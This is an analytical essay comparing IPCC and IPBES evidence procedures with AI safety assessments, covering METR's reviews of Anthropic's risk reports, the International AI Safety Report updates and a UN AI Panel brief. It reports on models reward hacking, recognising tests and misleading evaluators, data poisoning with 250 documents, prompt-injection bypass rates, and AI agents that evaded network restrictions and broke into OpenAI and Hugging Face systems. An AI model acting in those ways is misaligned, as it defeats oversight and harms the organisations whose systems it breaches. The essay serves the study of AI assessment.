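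A case from October 2026 shows how access to a company's internal evidence can change an assessment of its AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the fuller internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

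The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low, because the reason affects how long the finding will hold. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, the finding may well hold for the next model, but if the models cannot yet do much harm, it will stop holding as they improve, perhaps within months. An assessment panel that had only the public version could have repeated the correct conclusion but badly misjudged how long it would remain true.

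The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, METR staff saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models and spoke to researchers, but did not try the models. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic described a clear speed-up of less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

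Whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself can depend on a difference as small as that between 1.97 and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written after the reviewers had seen non-public material, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

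Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. All three reviews also concern one company, which chose to give METR access. If a company refuses, outsiders cannot tell how much its public account differs from its private one.

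Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks that outside evaluators should do more than check what companies say. They should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Publishing it would also expose evaluators who do poor work or are too friendly to the companies.

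The main objection, which Anthropic itself raises, is that publishing the details could add to the risk that the evaluators are studying if it would help competitors build powerful models sooner. That is a fair reason to withhold a training technique, but a weaker reason to withhold an example of monitoring that failed. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, which would let some reviewers see more than the public does. An assessment panel could work with this, but its readers would have to trust people who had seen evidence that the readers could not see.

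### Tests that change what they measure

Measuring the temperature of the atmosphere does not change how the atmosphere behaves. Some climate and biodiversity data come from people with an interest in what the data show. A government may understate its emissions, or a fishing fleet its catch, but scientists can compare these reports with measurements of the air or the fish stock.

In AI research, both developers and models can respond to the tests. Developers know which tests outsiders watch and can train their models to score well on them. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the companies' alignment tests. Models also find ways to score points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's staff search for it with language models and keywords, check suspicious runs by hand and correct the scores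 before publishing.

A model that can detect a test is harder to assess, because it may behave well only when it detects one. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The United Nations report warns that leading systems are getting better at producing misleading results that would help keep them in operation.

An assessor can estimate roughly how out of date an old capability figure is. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how misleading a test result is when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Publishing assessments more often would not help, because the newest models may be the best at detecting tests. Assessors could look for such differences by comparing test results with records of ordinary use, but companies hold most of those records too.

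### What the IPCC and IPBES would let authors cite

The IPCC's rules on sources owe much to a mistake in its 2007 report, where the panel wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It had taken the date from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The IPCC disowned the claim in 2010 and tightened its rules the following year, which largely fits the pattern Leclerc describes.

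Authors may still use grey literature (sources outside peer-reviewed journals) if they check its quality. The rules treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid sources of scientific information, and exclude blogs, social media and personal communications. Authors must send their support unit a copy of any source that is not publicly available, so that reviewers can ask to see it.

These rules would give odd results if applied to AI evidence. A system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and its test results, would count as an industry report. Authors could use one if satisfied with its quality, but they would often lack the data to judge. A preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, could in principle pass the same check, though the IPCC's cut-off dates normally require journal papers to have been accepted. METR publishes its updates on a blog, so a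 strict reader of the rules would reject them.

ErnestScribbler's analysis would be excluded for the same reason, even though the code is online and anyone can run it. Yet the rules would admit a company's test result that nobody outside the company can reproduce. They would also exclude the private version of Anthropic's report unless reviewers could see it. The IPCC seems right on this point, because a panel should not base a finding on a document that its reviewers are not allowed to read.

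IPBES has more experience with evidence that never reaches a journal. Under an approach its plenary adopted in 2017, authors look for indigenous and local knowledge from the start of an assessment. They hold workshops where people with that knowledge help frame the questions and later comment on how the drafts present what they said. Communities must give free, prior and informed consent to the use of their knowledge, and IPBES is supposed to bring the results back to them.

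An AI panel could also use structured workshops with a public record to collect what company engineers know but have not published. This would be better than relying on private conversations. But the panel should not adopt the consent rule, which protects communities with little power from outsiders who might exploit what they know. A company that sells the product under assessment has plenty of power and a direct interest in the findings. If it could withdraw unwelcome results, the panel would see a selection that favors the company.

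The AI Safety Report already accepts high-quality work without peer review, which is the only workable rule in a field that moves this fast. It is harder to decide which work is high quality when no journal has judged it. Whether outsiders can check a source is a better guide than where it appeared. Authors could ask whether the method is public, whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test, and who could have removed parts of the text. Some system cards would then count for much more than others, and a preprint with open data could count for more than any of them. The report's wording would have to show these differences in weight.

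### The evidence dilemma

All this makes the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late, harder than in climate policy. Delay has been harmful there too, but each further decade of temperature records added evidence about the same planet and helped narrow the same questions. A careful two-year study of an AI model may end after the developer has withdrawn the model. Researchers can then say with confidence how that model affected its users, but must still debate how far the finding applies to the current one. Waiting therefore reduces uncertainty less than it does in climate science, and at the pace shown by METR's indicator, it does more harm.

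The dilemma is less severe where the evidence exists but governments have not seen it. No one can yet measure the long-term effects of AI agents on the labour market, so governments will have to wait or act without knowing them. But a company already has records that bear on how well it monitors its own models. Governments could require it to show those records to independent reviewers without first settling how dangerous the models are.

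Governments can also decide in advance what they will do if a particular sign appears. Anthropic took this approach when it set an early-warning threshold at a point where it expected the risk still to be low. But it can be hard to tell when such a point has been reached. In METR's November review, the evaluators had far more information than any government outside the process, yet they could say only that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold. A threshold also needs an indicator that is reliable at that level, and by May METR's time horizons had become unreliable above 16 hours.

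## How do long reports cope with evidence that changes during the writing?

Researchers keep publishing while an assessment is being written, so its authors eventually have to stop adding studies. The IPCC sets a literature cut-off, the date by which a journal must have accepted a paper for authors to use it. The IPCC also has a procedure for correcting mistakes in the finished report, and scientists outside the panel update some of the report's numbers every year. The AI Safety Report has a cut-off too, but its own writers produce the updates.

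### The literature cut-off

Each IPCC working group sets its literature cut-off date at the start of the process. According to IPCC (2024), the cut-off is meant to keep the report as current as is practical while leaving authors time to evaluate everything they cite. It also helps reviewers, who need to be able to read a study to judge whether the report represents it fairly.

Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, had two cut-off dates for the papers it cited in the sixth cycle. Researchers had to submit a paper to a journal by 1 November 2020, five days before the chapter authors handed in their second draft. The journal then had to accept the paper by 1 September 2021, two days before the final draft was due (IPCC, 2021). Chapter authors could therefore cite a paper that a journal was still considering, and outside reviewers could read it during that time.

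The IPCC gives the cut-off dates for all three working groups. The synthesis report followed on 20 March 2023, according to the Climate Institute's *Sixth Assessment Report* page.

| Working group | Cut-off for accepted papers | Summary approved | Cut-off to approval | Cut-off to synthesis report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, physical science | 31 January 2021 | 6 August 2021 | 187 days | 778 days |
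| II, impacts and adaptation | 1 September 2021 | 27 February 2022 | 179 days | 565 days |
| III, cutting emissions | 11 October 2021 | 4 April 2022 | 175 days | 525 days |

The lag to approval was about six months in each case, but this understates the delay. Counting from the deadline for researchers to submit their papers, Working Group II's lag was almost 16 months. The synthesis report draws on the three volumes and the cycle's special reports, so the newest evidence it took from the three volumes was 17 to 26 months old when the synthesis came out.

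Dealing with governments takes up most of the six months. Working Group II's support unit spent September 2021 compiling the final draft, governments had eight weeks to comment on it, and another 11 weeks passed before the approval session opened. A body that does not need government approval can cut most of this delay without giving its authors less time to read. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February, a lag of about two months.

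A cut-off can also move. When the pandemic delayed its approval session, Working Group I extended its cut-off of 30 September 2020 by four months, according to *IPCC*, a notice from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). Without the extension, the lag would have been ten months.

### Sea level in the 2007 report

A cut-off excludes studies that arrive too late. The IPCC's 2007 chapter on sea level had a different problem, because the new observations were available but it was unclear how to interpret them.

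Ice sheets lose ice when their surface melts and when glaciers carry it into the sea. Models in 2007 could simulate the melting reasonably well, but not changes in how fast the glaciers flowed. Some glaciers in Greenland and ice streams in West Antarctica had recently sped up, and nobody could predict whether they would slow down, stay at the new speed or speed up further.

The IPCC (2007) chapter assumed that the ice would keep flowing at the same speed. It added the central estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea level in 1993–2003 to half of Greenland's, treated the total as the effect of the recent acceleration in ice flow, and carried that contribution forward unchanged.

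They also worked out two alternatives. If the acceleration was a temporary adjustment that would fade over the coming decades, the projected rise would be 0.02 metres smaller. If the flow instead increased in proportion to global temperature, the upper bound would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher, according to the IPCC (2007) chapter summary. They stressed in the caption to an IPCC (2007) chart of the projections that they could not assess how likely these possibilities were.

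Assuming constant flow left out 10 to 20 centimetres of potential rise but only 2 centimetres of potential fall, so the choice was less neutral than it may have looked.

The main table in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* gave a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, across six emission scenarios. Its heading stated that the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The extra 0.1 to 0.2 metres appeared in the text, along with a warning that "larger values cannot be excluded". The *Summary* said that ice flow was too poorly understood to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

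Many readers saw only the table. The 2001 report had given a range of 0.09 to 0.88 metres, so the top of the range seemed to have dropped by almost 30 centimetres. Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast. A footnote explained that the 2001 figures ran to 2100 instead of the 2090s, and that the two reports would have had similar ranges if they had treated uncertainty the same way. A minister's staff had to read the table heading, the paragraph and the footnote together to learn that the outlook had not improved.

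GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart from an environmental information centre in Norway, handled this better. It shows the range from models as a dark bar and extends it with a lighter one for the poorly understood contribution from ice. But the lighter bar still ends at an upper limit, which the IPCC had declined to give.

Later reports included the missing process in their main range. The figures below are for each report's highest-emission scenario and use slightly different baseline years.

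| Report | Projected rise | Rapid changes in ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m by the 2090s | Outside the range; the text gives an example of 0.1–0.2 m more |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 | Inside the range, except for a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 | Inside the range, with a separate low-confidence outcome approaching 2 m |

Coastal planners therefore waited six years for a main range that included faster ice flow, and another eight for the summary to put a number on the extreme case. A special report had raised the range in 2019. Scientists still did not understand the ice sheets well enough in 2021 to give the extreme case a probability, but that year's report included the number next to the main range and labelled it low confidence. The 2007 report could have done much the same with its own example, which had already been calculated.

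Assessors of AI often face this choice. They may know, for instance, that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, but not how much this distorts the scores. If they report the scores in a table and mention the problem only in the text, many readers will assume the scores are accurate.

### The glacier error and the correction procedure

The claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 came from the same 2007 assessment, but it was a plain mistake. It appeared in Working Group II's chapter on Asia, which called the likelihood "very high", but not in the summary for policymakers. The IPCC did not disown it until January 2010, more than two and a half years later.

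That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. A committee under the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August 2010. It judged the assessment process a success overall, but found that those who wrote the glacier passage had not properly considered some of the reviewers' comments on it. The problem therefore lay partly in the weak source and partly in the failure to act on a review that had worked.

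To focus authors on the comments that mattered, the committee proposed that review editors summarize the most important issues. Authors would answer these in detail, reply briefly to lesser points, and not respond to editorial ones. This would suit a fast assessment of AI. The AI Safety Report does not have to publish responses to reviewers, and answering the ten or twenty most serious objections to each chapter would take far less work than producing the IPCC's full record of responses.

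The IPCC revised its rules over the next two years, and its decisions in Kampala in November 2011 covered the review process (IPCC, 2011). Under its current procedures, working groups should also have any material that overlaps with another group's subject checked by that group's authors. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, included glacier researchers who might well have caught the wrong date in such a check.

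A protocol for correcting errors, adopted in May 2011, works as follows:

1. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current co-chairs of the working group.
2. The co-chairs and their bureau decide whether to act. If they do, or cannot agree, they consult the lead authors of the chapter.
3. If the authors accept that there is an error, they draft a correction for the bureau to approve. Where they need more expertise, a review team with at least two outside experts has two months to propose one.
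4. If the authors reject the claim, the co-chairs appoint a small group to judge it.
5. If a correction remains in dispute after an independent committee has looked at it, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum" that explains the disagreement and leaves it for a later assessment.

A complaint can take six months and still leave the text unchanged. If the authors reject it, the co-chairs have two months to appoint the group, the group has two months to respond, and the authors then have two more to explain in writing why the text was right.

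The protocol covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody may use it to add knowledge that appeared after the cut-off or to reinterpret the evidence. The glacier date would qualify, but the 2007 sea-level range would not, because the report correctly described what the range left out. This limit prevents endless reopening of a text that governments have accepted. It also means that the IPCC's only formal way to replace an outdated finding is to write another report.

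### Annual updates from outside the IPCC

*Indicators of Global Climate Change*, an annual peer-reviewed paper led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds, started to fill this gap in 2023. It updates some of the main numbers from Working Group I's 2021 volume with new data, using methods as close as possible to the original ones. Many of the researchers helped write the sixth assessment, but they publish as independent scientists and no government approves their text. The third edition came out in June 2025 with data to the end of 2024, a lag of less than six months, including journal review.

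| Indicator | IPCC, August 2021 | First edition, June 2023 | Third edition, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming caused by people, ten-year average | 1.07°C (2010–2019) | 1.14°C (2013–2022) | 1.22°C (2015–2024) |
| Carbon dioxide people can still emit with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C | 500 billion tonnes from 2020 | 250 billion tonnes from 2023 | 130 billion tonnes from 2025 |

The warming estimate barely needed an update, since 1.22°C is still within the range of 0.8 to 1.3°C that the IPCC gave in 2021. The estimate of the remaining carbon budget did need one, because a government still using the IPCC's figure in 2025 would have overestimated the budget almost fourfold.

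Emissions explain only some of that fall. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 120 billion in the three years to the first edition, but the budget shrank by 250 billion. The rest of the fall came from newer data and revised estimates, including estimates of how other pollutants affect the temperature. So the update involves scientific judgement, and the IPCC's reviewers and member governments have no formal part in it.

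Splitting the work between a slow, authoritative report and a fast update seems to work well for these indicators. The IPCC settled the methods in a long, open process, and a much smaller group can now apply them every year. Users can see whether a number changed because of the climate or because of the method. One weakness is that the old and new figures have different standing, so a government that dislikes the new one can keep citing the old one, which comes from a report it formally accepted.

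The updates also cover only emissions, temperatures and similar quantities, and leave out most of what Working Groups II and III assess, such as the damage to farming or the cost of clean energy. They would not have solved the sea-level problem of 2007 either, because the authors lacked a method for projecting ice flow, and new data alone could not have supplied one.

The main obstacle to copying this arrangement for AI is that capability tests go out of date along with their results, as METR's time-horizon tasks did. An annual or even monthly table of capability indicators would be easy to produce and would help keep the results current. But whoever updates it would have to decide again each time what to measure, which is a job for assessors.

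### The key updates to the AI Safety Report

Bengio's team had the main report's writers cover new evidence between editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* in October 2025 and the Second Key Update in November. In the foreword to the first, Bengio explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". In AAP's press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, he said the aim was to keep decision-makers informed ahead of the 2026 edition.

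| | First key update | Second key update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Scope | New capabilities and what they mean for selected risks | Technical safeguards and risk management | Capabilities, emerging risks and risk management |
| Length | About a tenth of the 2026 edition | Similar to the first | About 150 pages of main text |
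| Writers besides Bengio | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Outside reviewers thanked | 5 people | 3 people | About 70 people, 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies |

The team kept the advisory panel of government nominees, which gave technical feedback on both updates, but seems to have cut back on outside review. The cut may be smaller than the acknowledgements suggest, because the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) page names four Australian organisations as contributors to the October update, and all four are also listed as reviewers of the 2026 edition.

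The first update mattered most for capabilities. The January 2025 report used evidence from late 2024, before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had made most of their progress. By October, the best models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Within a year, the length of software and reasoning tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours. The best score on a set of real programming problems had risen from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%.

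Bengio and colleagues were more careful about what this meant for risk. They reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released models with stronger safeguards against biological and similar misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI did so because they could not rule out that their models would help people make biological or similar weapons, although neither company had shown that its models would. Laboratory studies had found models that recognised tests and misled evaluators, but it was unclear whether this happened in ordinary use. The update changed little on jobs, because studies still found no clear effect on total employment or wages.

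The second update covered responses to these risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with a published safety framework had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Attackers who hid instructions in the material a model reads could still get past its safeguards about half the time, given ten attempts. Researchers had also found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. A policymaker who had read only the first update would have known that companies were adding safeguards, but not how easily attackers got around them.

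The updates' timing was less helpful than their content. The January report went eight and a half months without an update, then two came out within about six weeks, and the next full edition followed a little over two months later. So readers got the most help shortly before a new report was due anyway. Updates in May and September would have covered the year more evenly, though the team was still planning the second edition until July and may not have had the staff.

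Readers who compare the documents also face a milder form of the 2007 sea-level problem. The October document reported that AI could complete tasks of over two hours. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Capabilities had not fallen, but the October figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time, and the February figure evidently applies a stricter standard of success. The 2026 edition correctly shows an increase, from under ten minutes a year earlier, but readers who remembered the October figure could have inferred a decline. Using one measure throughout a cycle, as Forster's group tries to do, would have avoided this confusion.

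### AI tools for reading the literature

The IPCC's authors have more to read in every cycle. They cited over 66,000 sources in the sixth assessment, but the share of the field they cover has shrunk. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the number of studies cited in the first assessment equalled about 60% of the climate studies in a large database of journal articles, compared with about 15% for the sixth. Authors may have become more selective, but they could also be missing important work.

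Some researchers want to use AI to find and sort studies for the IPCC's seventh cycle. In the best-tested approach, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns to classify the rest. In a variant called active learning, the program shows experts the papers most likely to be relevant first and adjusts as they label them. Other programs group papers by topic, which can reveal regions or questions that few people have studied. One team already keeps a continuously updated map of research on climate policy.

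Al Khourdajie expects such tools to save authors time, to let them cover far more literature, and to apply the same criteria to every paper, which human screeners do less consistently. The objections mostly concern the next step, in which a language model summarises and weighs the studies. Many of the tools available in 2025 worked only from abstracts, sometimes misreported their sources, and could not judge the quality of a study or decide between conflicting results. Models have improved considerably since then, so these technical objections are probably weaker today.

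*Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) raises the problem that a machine-written synthesis could be just as accurate as an IPCC report and still lack its authority. Better models would not solve this, since the IPCC's reports have authority partly because hundreds of scientists from many countries argued their way to a shared view and governments then agreed on the summary.

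Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. Authors from developing countries may gain the most from help with translation and writing, and a ban could look like a way for rich countries to keep control. In one of the four scenarios that Buck and colleagues explore as thought experiments, people come to trust AI output more than human work. Outside groups could then run AI over the same literature to produce "shadow" assessments, and critics could claim that the IPCC had ignored better AI-assisted input. All member governments must agree in the plenary on any comprehensive AI policy, which could take years. In September 2025 the panel was still planning a workshop to consider whether it could use AI, and with what safeguards.

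Al Khourdajie describes two roles the IPCC could take. It could build and run its own AI tools, or it could assess the AI-assisted reviews that others publish, as it assesses any other literature. The second role needs less change to the rules, but IPCC authors would depend on whatever outside groups chose to review.

Neither tool would do much about the six months between the cut-off and approval, when the authors have finished reading and governments are commenting on the draft. The tools could help more in an AI assessment, where reading and writing take up most of the schedule. But a panel that relied on a commercial model to select and summarise the evidence would be using a product of one of the companies it was assessing. It could reduce that risk by leaving the final judgements to its experts and publishing its search terms and labelled samples, so others could repeat the screening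 with a different model.

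## Are special reports and fast-track assessments fast enough?

The IPCC and IPBES can each answer a question before their next main report is due. The IPCC writes special reports on single topics. IPBES can run a fast-track assessment, which has fewer stages than a standard one, or publish a report by experts it invites to a workshop. Special reports and fast-track assessments still take two to four years, but a workshop report can come out within months. The UN AI Panel's thematic briefs, which resemble workshop reports much more than special reports, can also come out within months.

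### Four environmental reports

| Report | Requested | Published | Months | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC special report on 1.5°C of warming | December 2015 | October 2018 | 34 | 91 |
| IPBES assessment of pollinators | December 2013 | February 2016 | 26 | 77 |
| IPBES workshop report on pandemics | 2020; workshop in late July | October 2020 | 3, from the workshop | 22 |
| IPBES assessment of business and biodiversity | July 2022 | February 2026 | 43 | 79 |

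Most of these waits would be very long for AI. At the slow end of the UN AI Panel's range, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow by about a third in three months, about 29-fold in 34 months and about 70-fold in 43 months.

Governments requested the 1.5°C report when they adopted the Paris Agreement, according to INBO, an international network of river basin organisations. They had just agreed to try to hold warming to that level, and little research existed on what this would take. The news site Deceleration reports that the IPCC accepted the invitation in April 2016, drafted an outline in August and approved it in October. Writing could therefore start only ten months after the request. Writing and review then took two years, about half as long as they took for the 2021 climate volume.

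The IPCC saved this time without dropping any stage of the process for a main volume, including the three rounds of comment and the line-by-line approval. The subject was narrower, the team was smaller, and governments had asked for the report to be delivered in 2018, which set a fixed deadline. According to Climate Home News' *37 things you need to know about 1.5C global warming*, the authors used more than 6,000 papers and dealt with 42,001 comments, and governments negotiated for six days over a 33-page summary. That is about 460 comments for each of the 91 authors and review editors, compared with nearly 400 each for the people drafting the 2021 volume, who had twice as long to deal with them.

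The review seems to have remained thorough despite this pressure, at least in places. Fischlin, Elgizouli and Gao (2019), the review editors of the first chapter, reported in *Final Report from IPCC Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5oC* that the chapter's authors had responded to all the issues raised. Governments' comments on the final draft of the summary, with the authors' replies, fill 270 pages in the record that the IPCC (2019) published. The United States, for example, wanted the summary to present the total uncertainty in the models and to compare their predictions with observed changes.

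The pollinator assessment was the quickest of the three that a plenary approved. IPBES planned it as a fast-track assessment in its first work programme, but it appears to have gone through two rounds of outside review, as a standard assessment does. That may be why David Obura, the chair of IPBES, called the business assessment the "first-ever fast-track" report, as quoted in Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary*.

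The business assessment took about five months longer than the 2019 global assessment of nature, which had nearly twice as many authors and went through the whole standard procedure. The plenary approved the start of work on the business assessment at its ninth session, in July 2022. (A document from IPBES (2026) wrongly dates that session to July 2023.) Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 8 February 2026* (2026) records the approval of the summary, and GLP, a network of land researchers, says the plenary accepted the full report at the same session.

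### What the fast track cuts

| Stage | Standard IPBES assessment | Fast-track assessment | Workshop report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed scoping | Experts nominated by governments and others | A small team picked by the expert panel | None |
| First outside review | Experts | Experts and governments together | A scientific peer review outside the formal procedure |
| Second outside review | Experts and governments | None | None |
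| Translation of the summary, final comments by governments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plenary | Accepts the report, approves the summary line by line | The same | Neither accepts nor approves |

Under the IPBES rules, a fast-track assessment skips one round of review and part of the scoping but keeps the open call for authors, the translation and the plenary. *Technical Guideline Series* (Gudde and Krug, 2023), which takes a file manager's perspective, likewise lists five milestones for a standard assessment, from first draft to approved text, and four for a fast-track one.

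Dropping a round of review saves less time than one might expect. The next fast-track assessment, on monitoring biodiversity, had a single outside review from 5 November 2025 to 7 January 2026, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *External Review Opens for IPBES Monitoring Assessment on Biodiversity and Nature’s Contributions*. A second round of the same length would have added nine weeks, plus a few months for revisions.

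Waiting for the plenary to meet can add even more time. After July 2022, IPBES governments met in August 2023, December 2024 and February 2026, so authors who narrowly missed one session had to wait more than a year for the next. A body that wants to save time should try to shorten this wait before it changes the review. The wait was less of a problem for the 1.5°C report, because the IPCC's plenary normally meets twice a year.

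The pandemics report avoided the wait. During the first months of COVID-19, the IPBES bureau and expert panel authorised a workshop. Its 22 experts met online from 27 to 31 July 2020, and their report came out on 29 October. Governments did not negotiate the text. The following year, the plenary thanked the participants and invited the experts preparing two larger assessments to consider the report (IPBES, 2021). Those assessments, one of which covered the links among biodiversity, water, food and health, came out in December 2024, more than four years after the workshop.

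I think this is the best of the environmental models for AI. A small group publishes quickly under its own name, and the people running a slower process later decide how much of the work to keep. Its weakness is that they don't have to say which findings they kept.

According to IISD's *IPBES Launches Business and Biodiversity Assessment*, IPBES delegates in February 2026 asked the bureau and expert panel to propose the nature, topics and timing of future reports. Even with slow procedures, an established body can be quicker than a new one that must first negotiate its own. Observers at the session thought IPBES might produce a report on pollution sooner than the new UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which still lacked basic institutional arrangements.

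### What special reports cost the main cycle

The IPCC had produced 14 special reports when *Reports*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the panel, was published. Three belong to the sixth assessment cycle: one on 1.5°C of warming, and two from 2019, on land and on the ocean and frozen regions. Together, these three had about 300 authors and review editors, compared with 743 for the cycle's three main volumes.

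The three special reports together took roughly 60% as much author time as the 2021 climate volume, assuming everyone worked the same number of hours a month. The special report teams worked for about 20 months each, and the 234 people on the 2021 volume worked for about 42 months.

Work on the 1.5°C report also overlapped with work on the 2021 volume. Governments approved the 1.5°C summary in the first week of October 2018, and the first internal draft of the 2021 volume was due by the middle of that month. Working Group I's leaders and support staff were responsible for both reports. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* lists "author drop-off" among the themes in authors' responses, though the pandemic is at least as likely a cause as the special reports.

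In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed that the IPCC would produce only one special report in its seventh cycle, on cities, a topic they had promised in 2016 to cover. They also ordered two methodology reports, which tell countries how to count emissions and removals. The limit on special reports spares the people writing the main volumes extra work, but a government with an urgent question about anything except cities has to wait for those volumes or rely on outsiders, such as the scientists who update the climate indicators every year.

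The AI bodies face the same problem on a smaller scale, because the same people write the short documents and the main reports. The UN AI Panel's members produced two briefs in the autumn of 2026, when they also had to prepare their first comprehensive report. A panel like this probably needs a yearly cap on rapid reports or separate staff to write them.

### How the UN AI Panel made its first brief

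Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN AI Panel published a brief about this on 21 September.

According to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The panel's brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face's announcement, but most of the useful evidence appeared late in that period. OpenAI issued a 38-page technical report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR published an independent investigation a few days later, which left the panel less than four weeks with both documents.

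In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. METR's investigation was small. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the summary reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026). OpenAI could redact the result, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

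Nearly everything the panel knew about events inside OpenAI therefore came from OpenAI or from three people whom OpenAI had let in. That is still better than a company's account alone. But the sources overlap, so agreement between the technical report and the METR investigation is weaker confirmation than if the investigators had collected their evidence separately.

The panel was careful about what it inferred. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, and it separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. It made no recommendations, and instead reviewed how people in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks. The panel was bolder in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), where it declared that "the traditional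 model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with support from other research.

The UN did not review or approve the brief's findings, and the panel mentions no outside reviewers in the press release. The resolution that created the panel leaves out its working methods because governments could not agree on them. The Council on Foreign Relations noted this in June and observed that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. No rule defines how much scrutiny a brief should get, so nobody outside the panel can say whether this one received the proper amount.

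The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders meet in New York. It promised to post updated versions at the same web address and keep the earlier ones available. At the end of September, the 21 September version was still current. The press release also needed more editing, because a quotation from one panel member repeats most of a sentence.

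The second brief, on AI capacity, came out on 22 November, the day before a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. No particular incident prompted it. According to Xinhua, the panel found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment but currently attract the least money. UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that safety protections are easier to get past in some of them. These findings will probably hold for years. They are better suited to an annual report than to an emergency bulletin, and the panel could have given outside experts two months to comment on them.

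### What the critics objected to

The fullest criticism of the first brief came two weeks later from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They object to the choice of case, the framing, the remedies and the panel's lack of transparency. Their main complaint is that the panel treated the incident as a failure to align a model, when it was a company's failure to secure and supervise its tests. They argue that the agents behaved as OpenAI had built them to, taking harmful shortcuts because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules.

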